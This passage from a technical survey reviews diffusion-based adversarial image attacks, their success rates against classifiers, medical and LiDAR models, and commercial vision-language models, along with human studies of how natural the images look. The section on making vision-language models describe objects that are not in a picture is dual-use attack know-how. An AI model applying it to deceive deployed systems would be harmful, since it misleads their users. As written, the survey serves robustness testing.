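All these attacks depend on how well the surrogate resembles the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no surrogate and instead assumes that the tester can send images to the target and see the probability it gives each class.

Their attack inverts the photograph through the last 5 of 20 steps, as DiffAttack does. It then alternates between denoising and searching, and changes the latent six times in all, once at the inverted latent and once after each of the five steps. The search borrows one of six existing query attacks designed for pixels. The most effective one, ZOsignSGD, adds random noise $u_k$ to the latent $z$, decodes the results and asks the target to classify them:

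$$
\hat g=\frac{1}{q\,\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(z+\eta\,u_k)-S(z)\big]\,u_k .
$$

$S$ is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class. With $q=30$ random directions per update, 60 queries allow two updates of the latent, each in the direction of the signs of $\hat g$. Each of the six searches may change an entry of the latent by at most 0.1. Together they use at most 360 queries per photograph, or 720 if each search is allowed 120.

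Yuhang Chen and colleagues used the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 without changing its weights. For each photograph, they used the class name as the prompt and tuned only the empty prompt's embedding. This attack needs even less preparation for a new dataset than the others, because it doesn't require a surrogate classifier trained on the same classes.

The eleven targets labelled 89.4% of the untouched photographs correctly on average. ZOsignSGD lowered this to 21.3% with 360 queries and 12.1% with 720. APA with the true gradient was the strongest of the transfer attacks that the group reran, lowering accuracy to 17.7%. ZOsignSGD had a lower LPIPS than APA (0.11 against 0.22) and took 10 seconds per picture on an L40 card with 360 queries, or 12 seconds with 720. After 360 queries, ConvNeXt labelled 34.3% of the pictures correctly, while the two MLPs labelled about 10% correctly.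 On four adversarially trained Inception-type networks, 360 queries lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 15.5%.

This comparison is not quite even, because a transfer attack sends the target nothing until the picture is finished, while the query attack receives hundreds of answers and makes a separate picture for each target. APA's 17.7% is also an average over all the available surrogates, and a tester could pick a good one or combine several. Running the same six query attacks directly on pixels with the same budgets would be a closer comparison and would show how much the diffusion model contributes, but the study doesn't do this.

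It does include an attack that uses only the target model's final label, adapted from the GAN-based query attack of 2022. Oddly, ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack was higher after 7,200 queries (45.2%) than after 360 (37.9%). The method moves each picture along the boundary between two classes towards the original photograph, and many end up so near the boundary that rounding the colour values to whole numbers restores the correct label.

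Another of the group's experiments is relevant to HAM's argument for changing the latent repeatedly. They compared their attack with a version that spent all 360 queries on the inverted latent. With each change limited to 0.1, ResNet-50's accuracy was 34.5% after the single change and about 22% after the repeated ones. But six changes of up to 0.1 allow more total change than one. When the single change's limit was raised to 0.15, accuracy was 20.9%, against 21.6% for repeated changes, and FID was slightly better (58.9 against 59.8), so repetition did not give better pictures at the same strength. It did cut the time from 47 seconds to 10, because each query decoded the current latent directly instead of finishing the denoising first.

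### Whether closer pictures transfer less

The next table compares the attacks. Every success rate uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate except the query attack's, which is the average over its eleven targets. The table also includes *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues), which uses the diffusion model's attention maps to find the object and changes only that region. Its prompt names the true class in the early steps and a closely related one later, so that a lorikeet keeps its outline but gains some of a cockatoo's details. The rates count as successes the photographs that the classifiers got wrong before any attack, which were between 7% and 12% in the studies that report them.

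| Attack | Other targets | Success rate | LPIPS | ACA in the same study | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | 9 | 59.3% | 0.14 | 59.5%, LPIPS 0.60 | 10 s |
| APA, latent | 9 | 88.0% | 0.23 | 59.5%, LPIPS 0.37 | 83 s |
| APA, prompt | 9 | 62.1% | 0.09 | 59.5%, LPIPS 0.37 | Not reported |
| IDATA | 10 | 62.7% | 0.13 | 60.5%, LPIPS 0.38 | Not reported |
| HAM | 9 | 66.6% | 0.20 | 63.9%, LPIPS 0.73 | 22 s |
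| ObjectAdv | 5 | 45.3% | 0.05 | 58.7%, LPIPS 0.34 | 15 s |
| Query attack, 360 queries | 11, queried directly | 78.7% | 0.11 | 61.4%, LPIPS 0.39 | 10 s |

ACA's LPIPS ranges from 0.34 to 0.73 across studies, so they must have computed it differently, perhaps with different networks or image sizes. The studies also measured times on different graphics cards, so only comparisons within a study mean much.

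Within the studies, most of the newer attacks transfer from ResNet-50 at least as well as ACA while staying closer to the photograph. ACA's large changes were therefore mostly unnecessary, and better gradients can improve both transfer and similarity to the photograph. Reruns by Yuhang Chen and colleagues support this. Averaged over surrogates, DiffAttack and ACA left almost the same accuracy (39.4% and 38.6%), although ACA's LPIPS was nearly three times as high.

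For any one attack, however, greater similarity usually reduces transfer. When APA searches over the prompt's embedding instead of the latent, LPIPS falls from 0.23 to 0.09 and the success rate from 88.0% to 62.1%. IDATA's restriction to coarse changes lowers LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138 and the success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, although Yi Pan and colleagues had expected coarse changes to transfer better. ObjectAdv has both the lowest LPIPS and the lowest success rate in the table. On the same five targets, DiffAttack reached 62.0%, but 36.7% when confined to the object.

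The query attack avoids the loss of transfer by searching on the target itself, but it involves a similar trade-off. Steering the denoising towards the target's second-ranked class lowered average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1% with the larger budget, but raised LPIPS from 0.11 to 0.16. As in NatADiff, such steering can add features of the wrong class to the image. A gentler variant uses 60 extra queries per step to find a small change to the prompt's embedding. This barely affected LPIPS, but accuracy was still 15.4% after 665 queries, compared with 12.1% when a similar number of queries was used on the latent alone.

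Zhao and colleagues show how much a ranking of attacks can depend on the similarity a tester requires. They counted the successes again, accepting only pictures with a PSNR above 22. PSNR measures closeness pixel by pixel, and this threshold means a typical difference of less than about 20 of the 255 colour levels. On the five other classifiers, ACA's average success rate dropped from 58.7% to 6.7% and DiffAttack's from 62.0% to 33.2%. ObjectAdv's dropped only from 45.3% to 40.8%, which put it ahead of both. When they filtered by FID instead, ACA kept 43.8% and DiffAttack 25.5%. The PSNR filter favours an attack that leaves the background alone. It would reject a picture with an intact object in front of a repainted wall, but accept one in which a small object had turned into something else.

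## Tests on other datasets and other kinds of model

Nearly all the results so far come from ImageNet, although the main attraction of a pretrained generator is that a tester can use it on any dataset. ImageNet is an easy case because it consists of web photographs of fairly common things with English names, and Stable Diffusion learned from web photographs with English captions. Researchers have tried few other datasets, and most of those tests used either ordinary photographs or a generator trained on the kind of data under test.

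### Scene photographs

Liu and colleagues ran Instruct2Attack on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 types of scene. They took ten photographs of each type, 3,650 in all, and attacked three classifiers, each with and without DiffPure. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD | StAdv | I2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.96% | 0.00% | 0.17% | 0.41% |
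| ResNet-50 | 53.70% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.61% |
| DenseNet-161 | 54.50% | 0.00% | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| ResNet-18 behind DiffPure | 50.88% | 44.63% | 36.26% | 26.68% |
| ResNet-50 behind DiffPure | 52.25% | 47.86% | 39.51% | 29.06% |
| DenseNet-161 behind DiffPure | 51.69% | 48.75% | 40.31% | 30.71% |

The undefended classifiers fail under all three attacks, so only the rows with DiffPure show which attack is strongest. In those rows it is clearly I2A, as it was on ImageNet.

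This is a mild test, however, because only the labels are new. Photographs of kitchens or beaches are much like the pictures used to train the editing model and the Stable Diffusion model it is built on.

Many scene types in Places365 overlap, which is partly why the classifiers got almost half the photographs wrong before any attack. The dataset has separate classes for mountains and snowy mountains, so the instruction "make it in snow" can change the correct answer. The rule against changing a picture's category applies only to the instructions that GPT-4 writes. The harmless-edit control, in which snow alone hardly lowered accuracy, covers only ImageNet.

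All three attacks also did relatively more damage here than on ImageNet. With DiffPure as the defense, ResNet-50 kept 56% of its accuracy under I2A, compared with 66% on ImageNet, and 92% under PGD, compared with 98%. Since PGD, a pixel attack, also did more damage, scene classes are probably easier to confuse, and I2A's editor may be no better at scenes than at objects.

### Chest X-rays

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) moved much further from ordinary photographs in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They used Stable Diffusion as the generator, with its weights frozen. They don't describe training it on X-rays or say which version they used.

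The attack encodes an X-ray, adds noise to the latent and decodes the network's first estimate of the clean latent, so denoising takes a single step. The text embedding that guides this step comes from the prompt "chest X-ray image of [placeholder] pathology", where the placeholder is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attack trains the text encoder until the classifier fails, whereas SD-NAE keeps the encoder fixed and changes one word's embedding. If several versions of an X-ray fool the classifier, the attack keeps the one closest to the original in pixel values.

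Pal and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two tasks: detecting atelectasis (the partial collapse of a lung) and assigning 15 labels at once. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Classifier | Atelectasis, before → after | 15 labels, before → after |
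|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 → 0.39 | 0.83 → 0.49 |
| ResNet | 0.76 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 0.45 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.44 |

In the examples shown, the attack made the model classify an X-ray with an infiltration as "no finding" and detect an effusion or an enlarged heart in X-rays labelled "no finding".

The fall in AUROC is large, but the study doesn't establish how much of it the search caused. Every attacked X-ray was compressed, noised, denoised and decoded by a model that may have learned little about X-rays. This process could blur the faint shadows on which a diagnosis depends, and Pal and colleagues report no AUROC for X-rays that went through it without an attack. Their defence tests don't settle this either. Blurring and JPEG compression raised EfficientNet's AUROC on the 15 labels by about 0.02 at most, which they take as a sign that the attack doesn't rely on faint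 noise. But blurring can't restore fine detail, so the result would be the same if reconstruction had destroyed it.

The reported AUROC values are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. In the atelectasis task, an attack succeeds when it moves the classifier's probability to the wrong side of 0.5. If every attack succeeded, every diseased X-ray would score below every healthy one, and AUROC would be 0. Pal and colleagues say they kept only successful images for evaluation, yet they report values from 0.39 to 0.56. Either many of the attacks must have failed, or the images must have been scored by a different classifier from the one attacked. The study gives no success rate that would show which happened.

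The pixel attacks in the comparison look weak too. A well-tuned white-box PGD attack normally fools an undefended network with changes too small to see. Here PGD lowered ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, although its images were on average very far from the originals (LPIPS 0.61, against 0.17 for the diffusion attack).

One clinician checked whether the images still supported the same diagnosis. The reading was unchanged for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of those from the 15-label task. The first figure is good evidence that most of the atelectasis images kept their label, though it relies on a single reader. In the second task, about a quarter of the readings changed, and a classifier that changes its answer on one of those images may be right. Doctors also sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings, so the attack may not have caused all of the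 changes. A second reading of untouched X-rays would have shown how often such disagreement occurs. Pal and colleagues call for several radiologists and a measure of their agreement.

The study suggests that a general-purpose generator can produce X-rays that look right to a clinician, at least when it makes small changes to a real one. It doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion could generate a convincing X-ray of a given disease from a prompt, which SD-NAE would require.

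### Generators trained on the data under test

Other attacks avoid the question by using a generator already trained on the domain. In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a separate diffusion model for each of three datasets: OpenAI's for ImageNet, and their own reproductions for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and CelebA (faces). At each denoising step, AdvDiffuser runs a short PGD attack on the partly denoised picture, keeping the change smaller than the noise at that step. The next step removes whatever looks unnatural. If the tester supplies a photograph, a saliency map protects the main object, as in ScoreAdv.

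The CelebA test used the adversarially trained male/female classifier from the 2018 GAN search. The attack had a success rate of 99.1%, compared with 91.1% for the GAN, and took about half as long. It also had a better FID (8.4 against 15.6). Xinquan Chen and colleagues also report success rates close to 100% against leading robust classifiers. The settings had to change with the dataset. CIFAR-10 needed 100 denoising steps with one PGD round each, while ImageNet needed 400 steps with up to 25 rounds each and a strength setting four times as high.

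In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) attacked a ResNet-18 that recognises 307 people. They inverted each face with a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, then optimised the latent, the model's weights or both, balancing LPIPS against the change in the classifier's output. In a white-box test on 500 pictures, all three versions succeeded at least 99.2% of the time, with FIDs between 36.6 and 37.9, compared with 30.7 for untouched photographs.

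Their black-box version takes its gradients from an Inception-v3, but it still queries the target model and continues until the target's prediction changes. In this setting, changing only the latent succeeded 59.2% of the time. Changing the weights succeeded every time, but FID rose to 96.9. The identity dataset is a subset of a CelebA-HQ collection, so the generator had probably trained on the faces under attack, which would mean this wasn't a test on new data.

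A second method in the same study copies part of one person's latent into another's. It needs no gradients through the diffusion model, takes about 20 seconds and succeeds about 99% of the time. But the label is the person's identity, and once enough of someone else's facial features are copied in, the picture no longer shows the first person. A classifier that then stops predicting the first person is correct.

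Laser scans all but require a specialised generator. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) represents each scan as an image of 64 by 1,024 pixels, in which every pixel holds a distance. The networks under attack label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. The generator is a latent diffusion model that other researchers had trained on LiDAR scenes, and its prompt is a map of the labels the scene should contain.

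The attack leaves the first half of the 50 denoising steps alone and then adds a push after each step:

$$
z_{t-1}\leftarrow z_{t-1}+s\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},
$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the network's average error over all labelled pixels. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every push equally long, so $s$ alone sets the strength. Starting the pushes after a quarter of the steps instead made the attack stronger but the scans less realistic, the same trade-off as in *AdvDiff*.

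Bouras and colleagues score the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels that both the network and the map assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then average over the classes. The attack took its gradient from CENet, not RangeNet++. At $s=6$, it lowered CENet's mIoU by 46.8% and RangeNet++'s by 40.1%.

These are relative drops from a very low starting point. On plain generated scans with no attack, CENet scored 9.19 out of 100 and RangeNet++ 18.91, so the attack took them to about 4.9 and 11.3. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that both networks, which were trained on real scans, do worse on generated ones. The attack's effect is clearer in common classes such as cars, where RangeNet++ fell from 68.5 to 31.3, so the attack does cause new errors. But even before the attack, the networks mostly couldn't label the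 generated scans correctly, although the generator was built for this one sensor. A tester who hadn't scored the plain scans might have blamed the attack for all the errors.

SegPGD, a pixel attack designed for this task, lowered both scores more at a medium setting (by 91.6% and 60.0%) than the diffusion attack did at its strongest (64.2% and 58.4%). The diffusion attack's scans were also further from real ones on a version of FID for LiDAR (136.1 against 107.8). Bouras and colleagues emphasise the comparison with a weaker SegPGD setting, where their attack transfers better (40.1% against 21.7%) with similar realism.

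### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in text, so they have no fixed list of classes. In *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make such models describe something that isn't in the picture. In one example, a model described the original picture as an autographed baseball and the altered one as a cow looking through a gate.

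AdvDiffVLM first uses Stable Diffusion to turn the false description into a target picture. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet then adds a little noise to the original photograph and removes it. Each denoising step also makes the picture's features, as computed by four versions of CLIP's image encoder, more like those of the target picture. A mask keeps most of the change away from the main object, and the whole process runs ten times.

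Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's reply mentioned the main object of the false description. AdvDiffVLM succeeded 91.2% of the time on LLaVA, 66.7% on BLIP-2, 58.6% on MiniGPT-4 and 43.8% on Img2LLM. AdvDiffuser, adapted to the same task, reached 27.4% at best. In a smaller test with 100 pictures on commercial models of the time, AdvDiffVLM's rates were 58% for ERNIE Bot, 37% for GPT-4V, 26% for Copilot and 17% for Gemini. The best pixel attack's rates, in the same order, were 50%, 35%, 25% and 12%. With so few pictures, most of the differences between the two attacks could be due to chance, but AdvDiffVLM was faster, taking 139 seconds per picture compared with 732 for the pixel attack.

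DiffAttack, by comparison, almost never made a classifier give a chosen wrong label when it had no access to that classifier's gradients. Guo and colleagues' goal was easier in one respect, because many different replies can mention a cow. Their surrogates were also more similar to the target models. LLaVA, for instance, itself uses a CLIP image encoder, which may explain why its rate is the highest.

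*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of attack to protect people's privacy. Recent vision-language models can often use the buildings, plants and light in a photograph to work out where it was taken, so the method alters the photograph before its owner shares it. While Stable Diffusion denoises the photograph's latent, gradients from GeoCLIP, a model that matches pictures with GPS coordinates, push the latent towards a false location. Two further terms keep the picture smooth and preserve its edges.

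Yining Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on everyday photographs and street views. The table shows how often the models' guesses for the everyday photographs were close to the true location, before and after protection.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% | 89.3% → 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% → 4.3% | 50.6% → 33.3% | 86.7% → 75.5% |
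| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% | 80.0% → 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% → 3.0% | 61.1% → 46.4% | 98.6% → 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% → 0.0% | 29.8% → 18.2% | 76.3% → 51.4% |

The method hides the street where a photograph was taken fairly well, but it hardly hides the region. It also doesn't move the models' guesses to the false location. In a test with false locations in Australia, China and India, GPT-5 still placed at least 90% of the photographs within 750 km of their true locations. The protection evidently removes or confuses some clues without adding convincing new ones.

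Three raters gave the protected photographs more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the originals. DiffPure lowered GPT-5's average error on protected photographs from 194 km to 50 km, still more than the 20 km for unprotected ones. Protecting one photograph takes about two minutes.

Both studies use ordinary photographs, so they don't test the generator on unfamiliar kinds of image, but they do extend the attacks to more kinds of model. Because CLIP and GeoCLIP are already trained, neither group had to train a surrogate for its dataset, which an attack on a new classifier often requires.

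### Why a general generator can fail

Stable Diffusion could fail on unfamiliar data for several reasons that follow from how the model works, though none of these studies measures them separately.

The generator may never have learned the dataset's subject. Denoising moves a picture towards what is common in the generator's training data, which contains far more healthy leaves than diseased ones. An attack that adds noise to a photograph of a diseased leaf and then removes the noise may also remove the disease. The classifier then correctly labels the leaf "healthy", but the tester records a successful attack. The same could happen to a faint shadow on a lung. This error is particularly awkward in medical testing because it looks just like a missed disease, the failure testers fear most.

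Class names cause trouble for any attack that uses a prompt. Plant diseases have names like rust, scab and mosaic, which mean other things in most captions. Early blight and late blight of tomato are different diseases, but a text encoder may connect "early" and "late" mainly with time. In SD-NAE, Lin and colleagues optimise the embedding of the class token, but technical names tend to break into several tokens, and with a long Latin name it isn't obvious which one to optimise. Optimising all of them gives the search more freedom to produce images that no longer show the disease. A tester could instead learn a new embedding for each disease from example photographs, but that is a form of training on the dataset.

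Compression loses detail before any attack begins. The usual latent has one number for every 48 colour values in the picture, and each position in its grid covers 8 by 8 pixels. The autoencoder learned to preserve what matters in everyday pictures, where the exact texture of a distant wall is unimportant. In a microscope slide or an X-ray, the diagnosis may depend on texture of that size.

Images in a new dataset can be too small or too large for the generator. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, which would give a latent of only 4 by 4, far smaller than those the denoising network normally handles. Enlarging the image to 512 by 512 fixes this, but it must be shrunk again for the classifier, which averages each 16 by 16 block of generated pixels into one and removes any finer change. Large medical images have to be shrunk before the generator can use them. They may also have thousands of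 grey levels, while the generator works with ordinary colour images that have 256 levels per channel.

Many images have no natural caption, but ACA relies on one to preserve an image's meaning while it changes the noise. For a photograph of a diseased plant, a captioning model might produce "a close-up of a green leaf", which fits every class and so does nothing to preserve the signs of disease. Range images and spectrograms are even harder to caption. Attacks that work without a prompt, such as HAM, avoid this problem.

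### Working through a new dataset

Suppose a tester has a classifier for tomato-leaf diseases and 1,000 labelled test photographs, each showing one leaf. Before choosing an attack, the tester can check whether the generator is suitable.

| Control | What to do | What a large drop in accuracy would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding | Pass each photograph through the autoencoder and back, with no noise and no attack | The latent loses details that the classifier needs |
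| Inversion or noising | Run the attack's full reconstruction with the search switched off | Denoising alters the disease or its surroundings |
| Harmless edit | Change the light or the background with the planned editor | The classifier fails on edited pictures without any search |
| Plain generated pictures | Generate each disease from a prompt, with no attack | The generator draws the wrong thing, or its style confuses the classifier |

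The first control takes a few minutes and can show that the whole plan won't work. If a leaf 200 mm long fills the width of a 512-pixel picture, each millimetre gets about 2.6 pixels, and one position in the latent grid covers about 3 mm of leaf. If a disease starts as spots 1 mm wide, several spots share one position, and the decoder may return a smooth green patch. Cropping the photograph to a 40 mm piece of leaf makes each spot about 13 pixels wide and much more likely to survive decoding, but the classifier must then work on crops too.

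The edit needs more thought than for ImageNet. "Make it in snow" is a poor choice because frost damages leaves, and any instruction that turns the picture yellow or brown produces what looks like a symptom. Softer light or a different background behind the leaf should be safe. A plant pathologist should still check a sample, because the model may also remove blemishes from the leaf when it changes the light.

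Plain generated pictures matter most if the tester wants to use SD-NAE or another attack that starts from a prompt. The pathologist should label them without seeing the prompts, with real photographs mixed in. If the pathologist can't tell which disease a picture is meant to show, the prompt can't serve as a label and the tester can't use these attacks. If the pathologist's labels match the prompts but the classifier's don't, the tester has found real errors without an attack, and an attack is worthwhile only if it finds more errors for the same effort. The LiDAR study shows that the score on plain generated data can be low even with a specialised generator.

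An invented example shows how the controls change the final result. Suppose the classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, 880 of those after encoding and decoding, and 820 of those after a harmless edit as well. An attack then leaves 120 correct, so its success rate, counted in the usual way, is 88%. But 180 photographs had already failed before the search began, so the search caused at most 700 failures among the remaining 820. If the pathologist finds that 210 of those 700 no longer show the original disease, 490 are left, and the attack's success rate on usable photographs is 490 out of 820, or 60%.

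If the controls go well, an attack that starts from photographs and inverts them only a few steps is the safest choice for such data, because it doesn't need the disease's name and keeps most of the leaf's layout in the latent. If encoding and decoding alone ruin the classifier's accuracy, changing the attack's settings won't help. The tester can instead crop the photographs, find a generator that works at higher resolution, or fine-tune the autoencoder on leaf photographs. Fine-tuning may well work best, but it means training part of a generator for the dataset, which using a pretrained model was meant to avoid.

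## Human rating studies of the resulting images

In the leaf example, a pathologist rejected 210 of 700 apparent successes because the images no longer showed the original disease. Few published attacks include this kind of check. When researchers did recruit human raters, they often asked about something other than the label, and readers can easily mistake the answers for evidence about the label.

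### Three questions about one picture

A rater can judge whether an image still shows its original class, whether it looks like a real photograph, and whether it looks unedited, and the answers often differ. A greyscale photograph of a spaniel still shows a spaniel and looks real, but it is obviously edited. An image of a tiger shark generated from a prompt for a great white can look real and unedited but has the wrong label.

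*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports two tests in which crowd workers evaluated thousands of adversarial scenes made with StyleGAN, some by changing the generator's noise and others by changing its style inputs. When three workers chose a label for each picture, their majority vote was correct for 99.7% of the noise-based pictures and 98.7% of the style-based ones. When workers judged whether the pictures were real or generated, they called only 74.3% and 70.8% real, respectively.

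The lower figures are mostly due to the generator. Workers called 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN pictures real, so the attack reduced that share by less than four percentage points. A realism study therefore needs unattacked pictures from the same generator for comparison. A study of visible editing needs untouched photographs, and a label study needs the same people to label unattacked pictures as well.

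### Correcting the success rate

For a robustness test, the label matters most. If an attack's reported success rate is $s$, and people find that a share $q$ of the misclassified pictures no longer show the original class, then

$$
\text{valid success rate}=s\,(1-q).
$$

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 800 of 1,000 attacked pictures, a success rate of 80%. Human raters find that 200 of those 800 no longer show the original class. The other 600 are valid successes, so the valid success rate is 60%.

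Checking all 800 pictures may cost too much. If people check a random 100 and reject 25, the true share of rejects is plausibly between about 18% and 34%, which puts the valid success rate between 53% and 66%. A larger sample would be needed to distinguish two attacks whose valid success rates differ by five points.

*AdvDiff* reports enough data to roughly correct attack success rates for images that people rejected. Its 20 raters rejected 42.5% of the GAN search's handwritten digits and 10.2% of AdvDiff's. Against an adversarially trained LeNet5, the reported success rates were 79.4% for the GAN search and 88.6% for AdvDiff. Multiplying these rates by the shares of images that raters accepted gives about 46% and 80%, which widens AdvDiff's lead from 9 points to 34. This correction is approximate because raters saw only 50 images per method, and *AdvDiff* doesn't specify which classifier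 those images were meant to fool.

How a study combines its raters' answers also affects the result. The 10.2% figure (102 marks out of 1,000 judgements) could mean that about five of the 50 pictures looked wrong to everyone, or that nearly all 50 looked wrong to two people each. A majority vote would reject about 10% of the pictures in the first case and none in the second.

*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) reports majority votes from sixty people who labelled 200 pictures in ten classes. The pictures came from an attack that far exceeded the usual pixel limits. The majority label was correct for 94% of the altered photographs but only 70% of the adversarial pictures generated from scratch. At those rates, a reported success rate of 90% would fall to about 85% for the photographs and 63% for the generated pictures. Starting from a labelled photograph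 evidently helps preserve the label but doesn't guarantee it.

### The SCOOTER study

The largest rating study of these attacks tests whether people notice the edit. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, first define what they call an unrestricted adversarial example. They start from a photograph $x$ with exactly one correct label, which the classifier $f$ gets right. The altered picture $x'$ must come from a change that isn't defined by a pixel limit, and it must satisfy three conditions:

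$$
\begin{aligned}
h(x')&=h(x) &&\text{(people keep the label)}\\
f(x')&\neq h(x') &&\text{(the classifier is wrong)}\\
|\,r(x')-r(x)\,|&\le\Delta &&\text{(people don't notice the edit)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h$ is the label people most often give a picture, and $r$ is their average rating of how modified it looks. The tolerance $\Delta$ is 0.2 on a scale from $-2$ to $+2$. The ratings are relative to ordinary photographs from the same dataset, because ImageNet contains many old, badly lit pictures that people today may find odd. The definition leaves out pictures generated from scratch, such as SD-NAE's, because they have no original photograph.

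This definition is stricter than the one used for most attacks, which requires only that the image look natural and have the right label. The study measures whether the classifier is wrong and whether people notice the edit, but participants don't label the images.

Fazlija and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test with five pictures, because many of the attacks change colours. They then read an explanation of common edits and had to identify the altered photograph in at least five of six pairs. The alterations had been made by hand in an online editor.

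In the main task, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial pictures from one attack, shown one at a time in random order. The scale ran from "definitely modified" ($-2$) to "definitely real" ($+2$). Six extra pictures tested attention. Three were severely distorted, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. People who failed two or more of these checks were excluded, leaving 346 people who gave 34,600 ratings.

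All the attacks started from the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs and had full access to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each photograph showed one ImageNet object and had no visible edits. The classifier labeled all of them correctly, so an unchanged photograph couldn't count as a successful attack.

Three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, uses a colouring network, and NCF takes realistic colours from a library. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA alter a photograph's latent representation, while AdvPP draws samples that are both likely to fool the classifier and close in meaning to the original photograph.

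### Testing whether two averages are close enough

SCOOTER uses an equivalence test, known as two one-sided tests (TOST), to check whether an edit goes unnoticed. An ordinary significance test can't prove this, because it may find no difference between the ratings of real and altered pictures only because the study had too few raters. TOST starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2, and tests each direction separately. An attack passes only if both p-values are below 0.05.

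To choose the tolerance, Fazlija and colleagues simulated 50 million groups of 50 raters for each colour attack. The average rating of real photographs varied most in the SemAdv experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11, so they treated a difference of up to 0.2 as normal fluctuation. They drew every group for an attack from the same 61 to 74 people, so the groups overlapped heavily and probably varied less than groups of new raters would. An early plan for the study, in *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), called for 690 people per attack.

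The margins in the results are so large that neither choice matters. The table's last column gives the share of adversarial images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, also rated as modified.

| Attack | Raters | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, adversarial | Average rating, real | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
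| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. AdvPP had the smallest gap, at more than five times the tolerance. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that two averages differ, but the p-value for the hypothesis that people rate real photographs more than 0.2 higher was 1.000 for every attack. A test in the opposite direction would therefore have given a p-value close to zero.

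Fazlija and colleagues also describe the flaws in the images. NCF often put strong, unrealistic colours over the whole image. DiffAttack changed edges in the background, which could leave textures too smooth or damage written text. ACA produced essentially new images that only vaguely resembled the original photograph, and it often made the main object abstract.

In a follow-up test, 53% of the rated ACA pictures also fooled all four ordinary classifiers, compared with 17% for DiffAttack. As with ACA's earlier transfer results, this could mean that the attack transfers well or that many of its pictures no longer show the original object. The ratings don't show which explanation is correct.

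In a seventh experiment, 50 people rated pictures from an attack designed to transfer. Only 108 of the attack's 2,966 attempts fooled the robust ResNet-50. The pictures' average rating was −0.52, about the same as AdvPP's, and they also failed the equivalence test.

### How the question changes the answer

Other studies have reported better results, partly because they gave raters an easier question. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduced Diff-PGD, a version of the PGD pixel attack. Before each step, it adds noise to the picture, removes it with a diffusion model, and calculates the classifier's error on the cleaned picture. The search therefore favours changes that survive cleaning and look less like noise.

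Xue and colleagues surveyed 87 people, most of whom knew little about adversarial attacks. Each of ten questions showed a clean photograph, a PGD version and a Diff-PGD version side by side, and people selected every picture that looked realistic. They chose the Diff-PGD pictures more often than the PGD ones.

The survey result supports the claim that Diff-PGD's images look better than PGD's, but PGD was a weak baseline. It could change each colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels, enough to leave visible noise. Participants also learned from the survey that some pictures contained malicious noise, so they may have looked for noise instead of judging realism. They saw the clean photograph next to the altered ones, so they could find differences they might have missed in a single picture.

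*SemanticAdv* (2019) edits features such as hair colour in portraits and is a different attack from SemAdv. It showed people an original and an adversarial picture together for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. People chose the adversarial picture in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for a pixel attack. A
 share of 50% would mean they had no preference. SemanticAdv's share rose to 45.4% when the attack had to meet a less demanding threshold.

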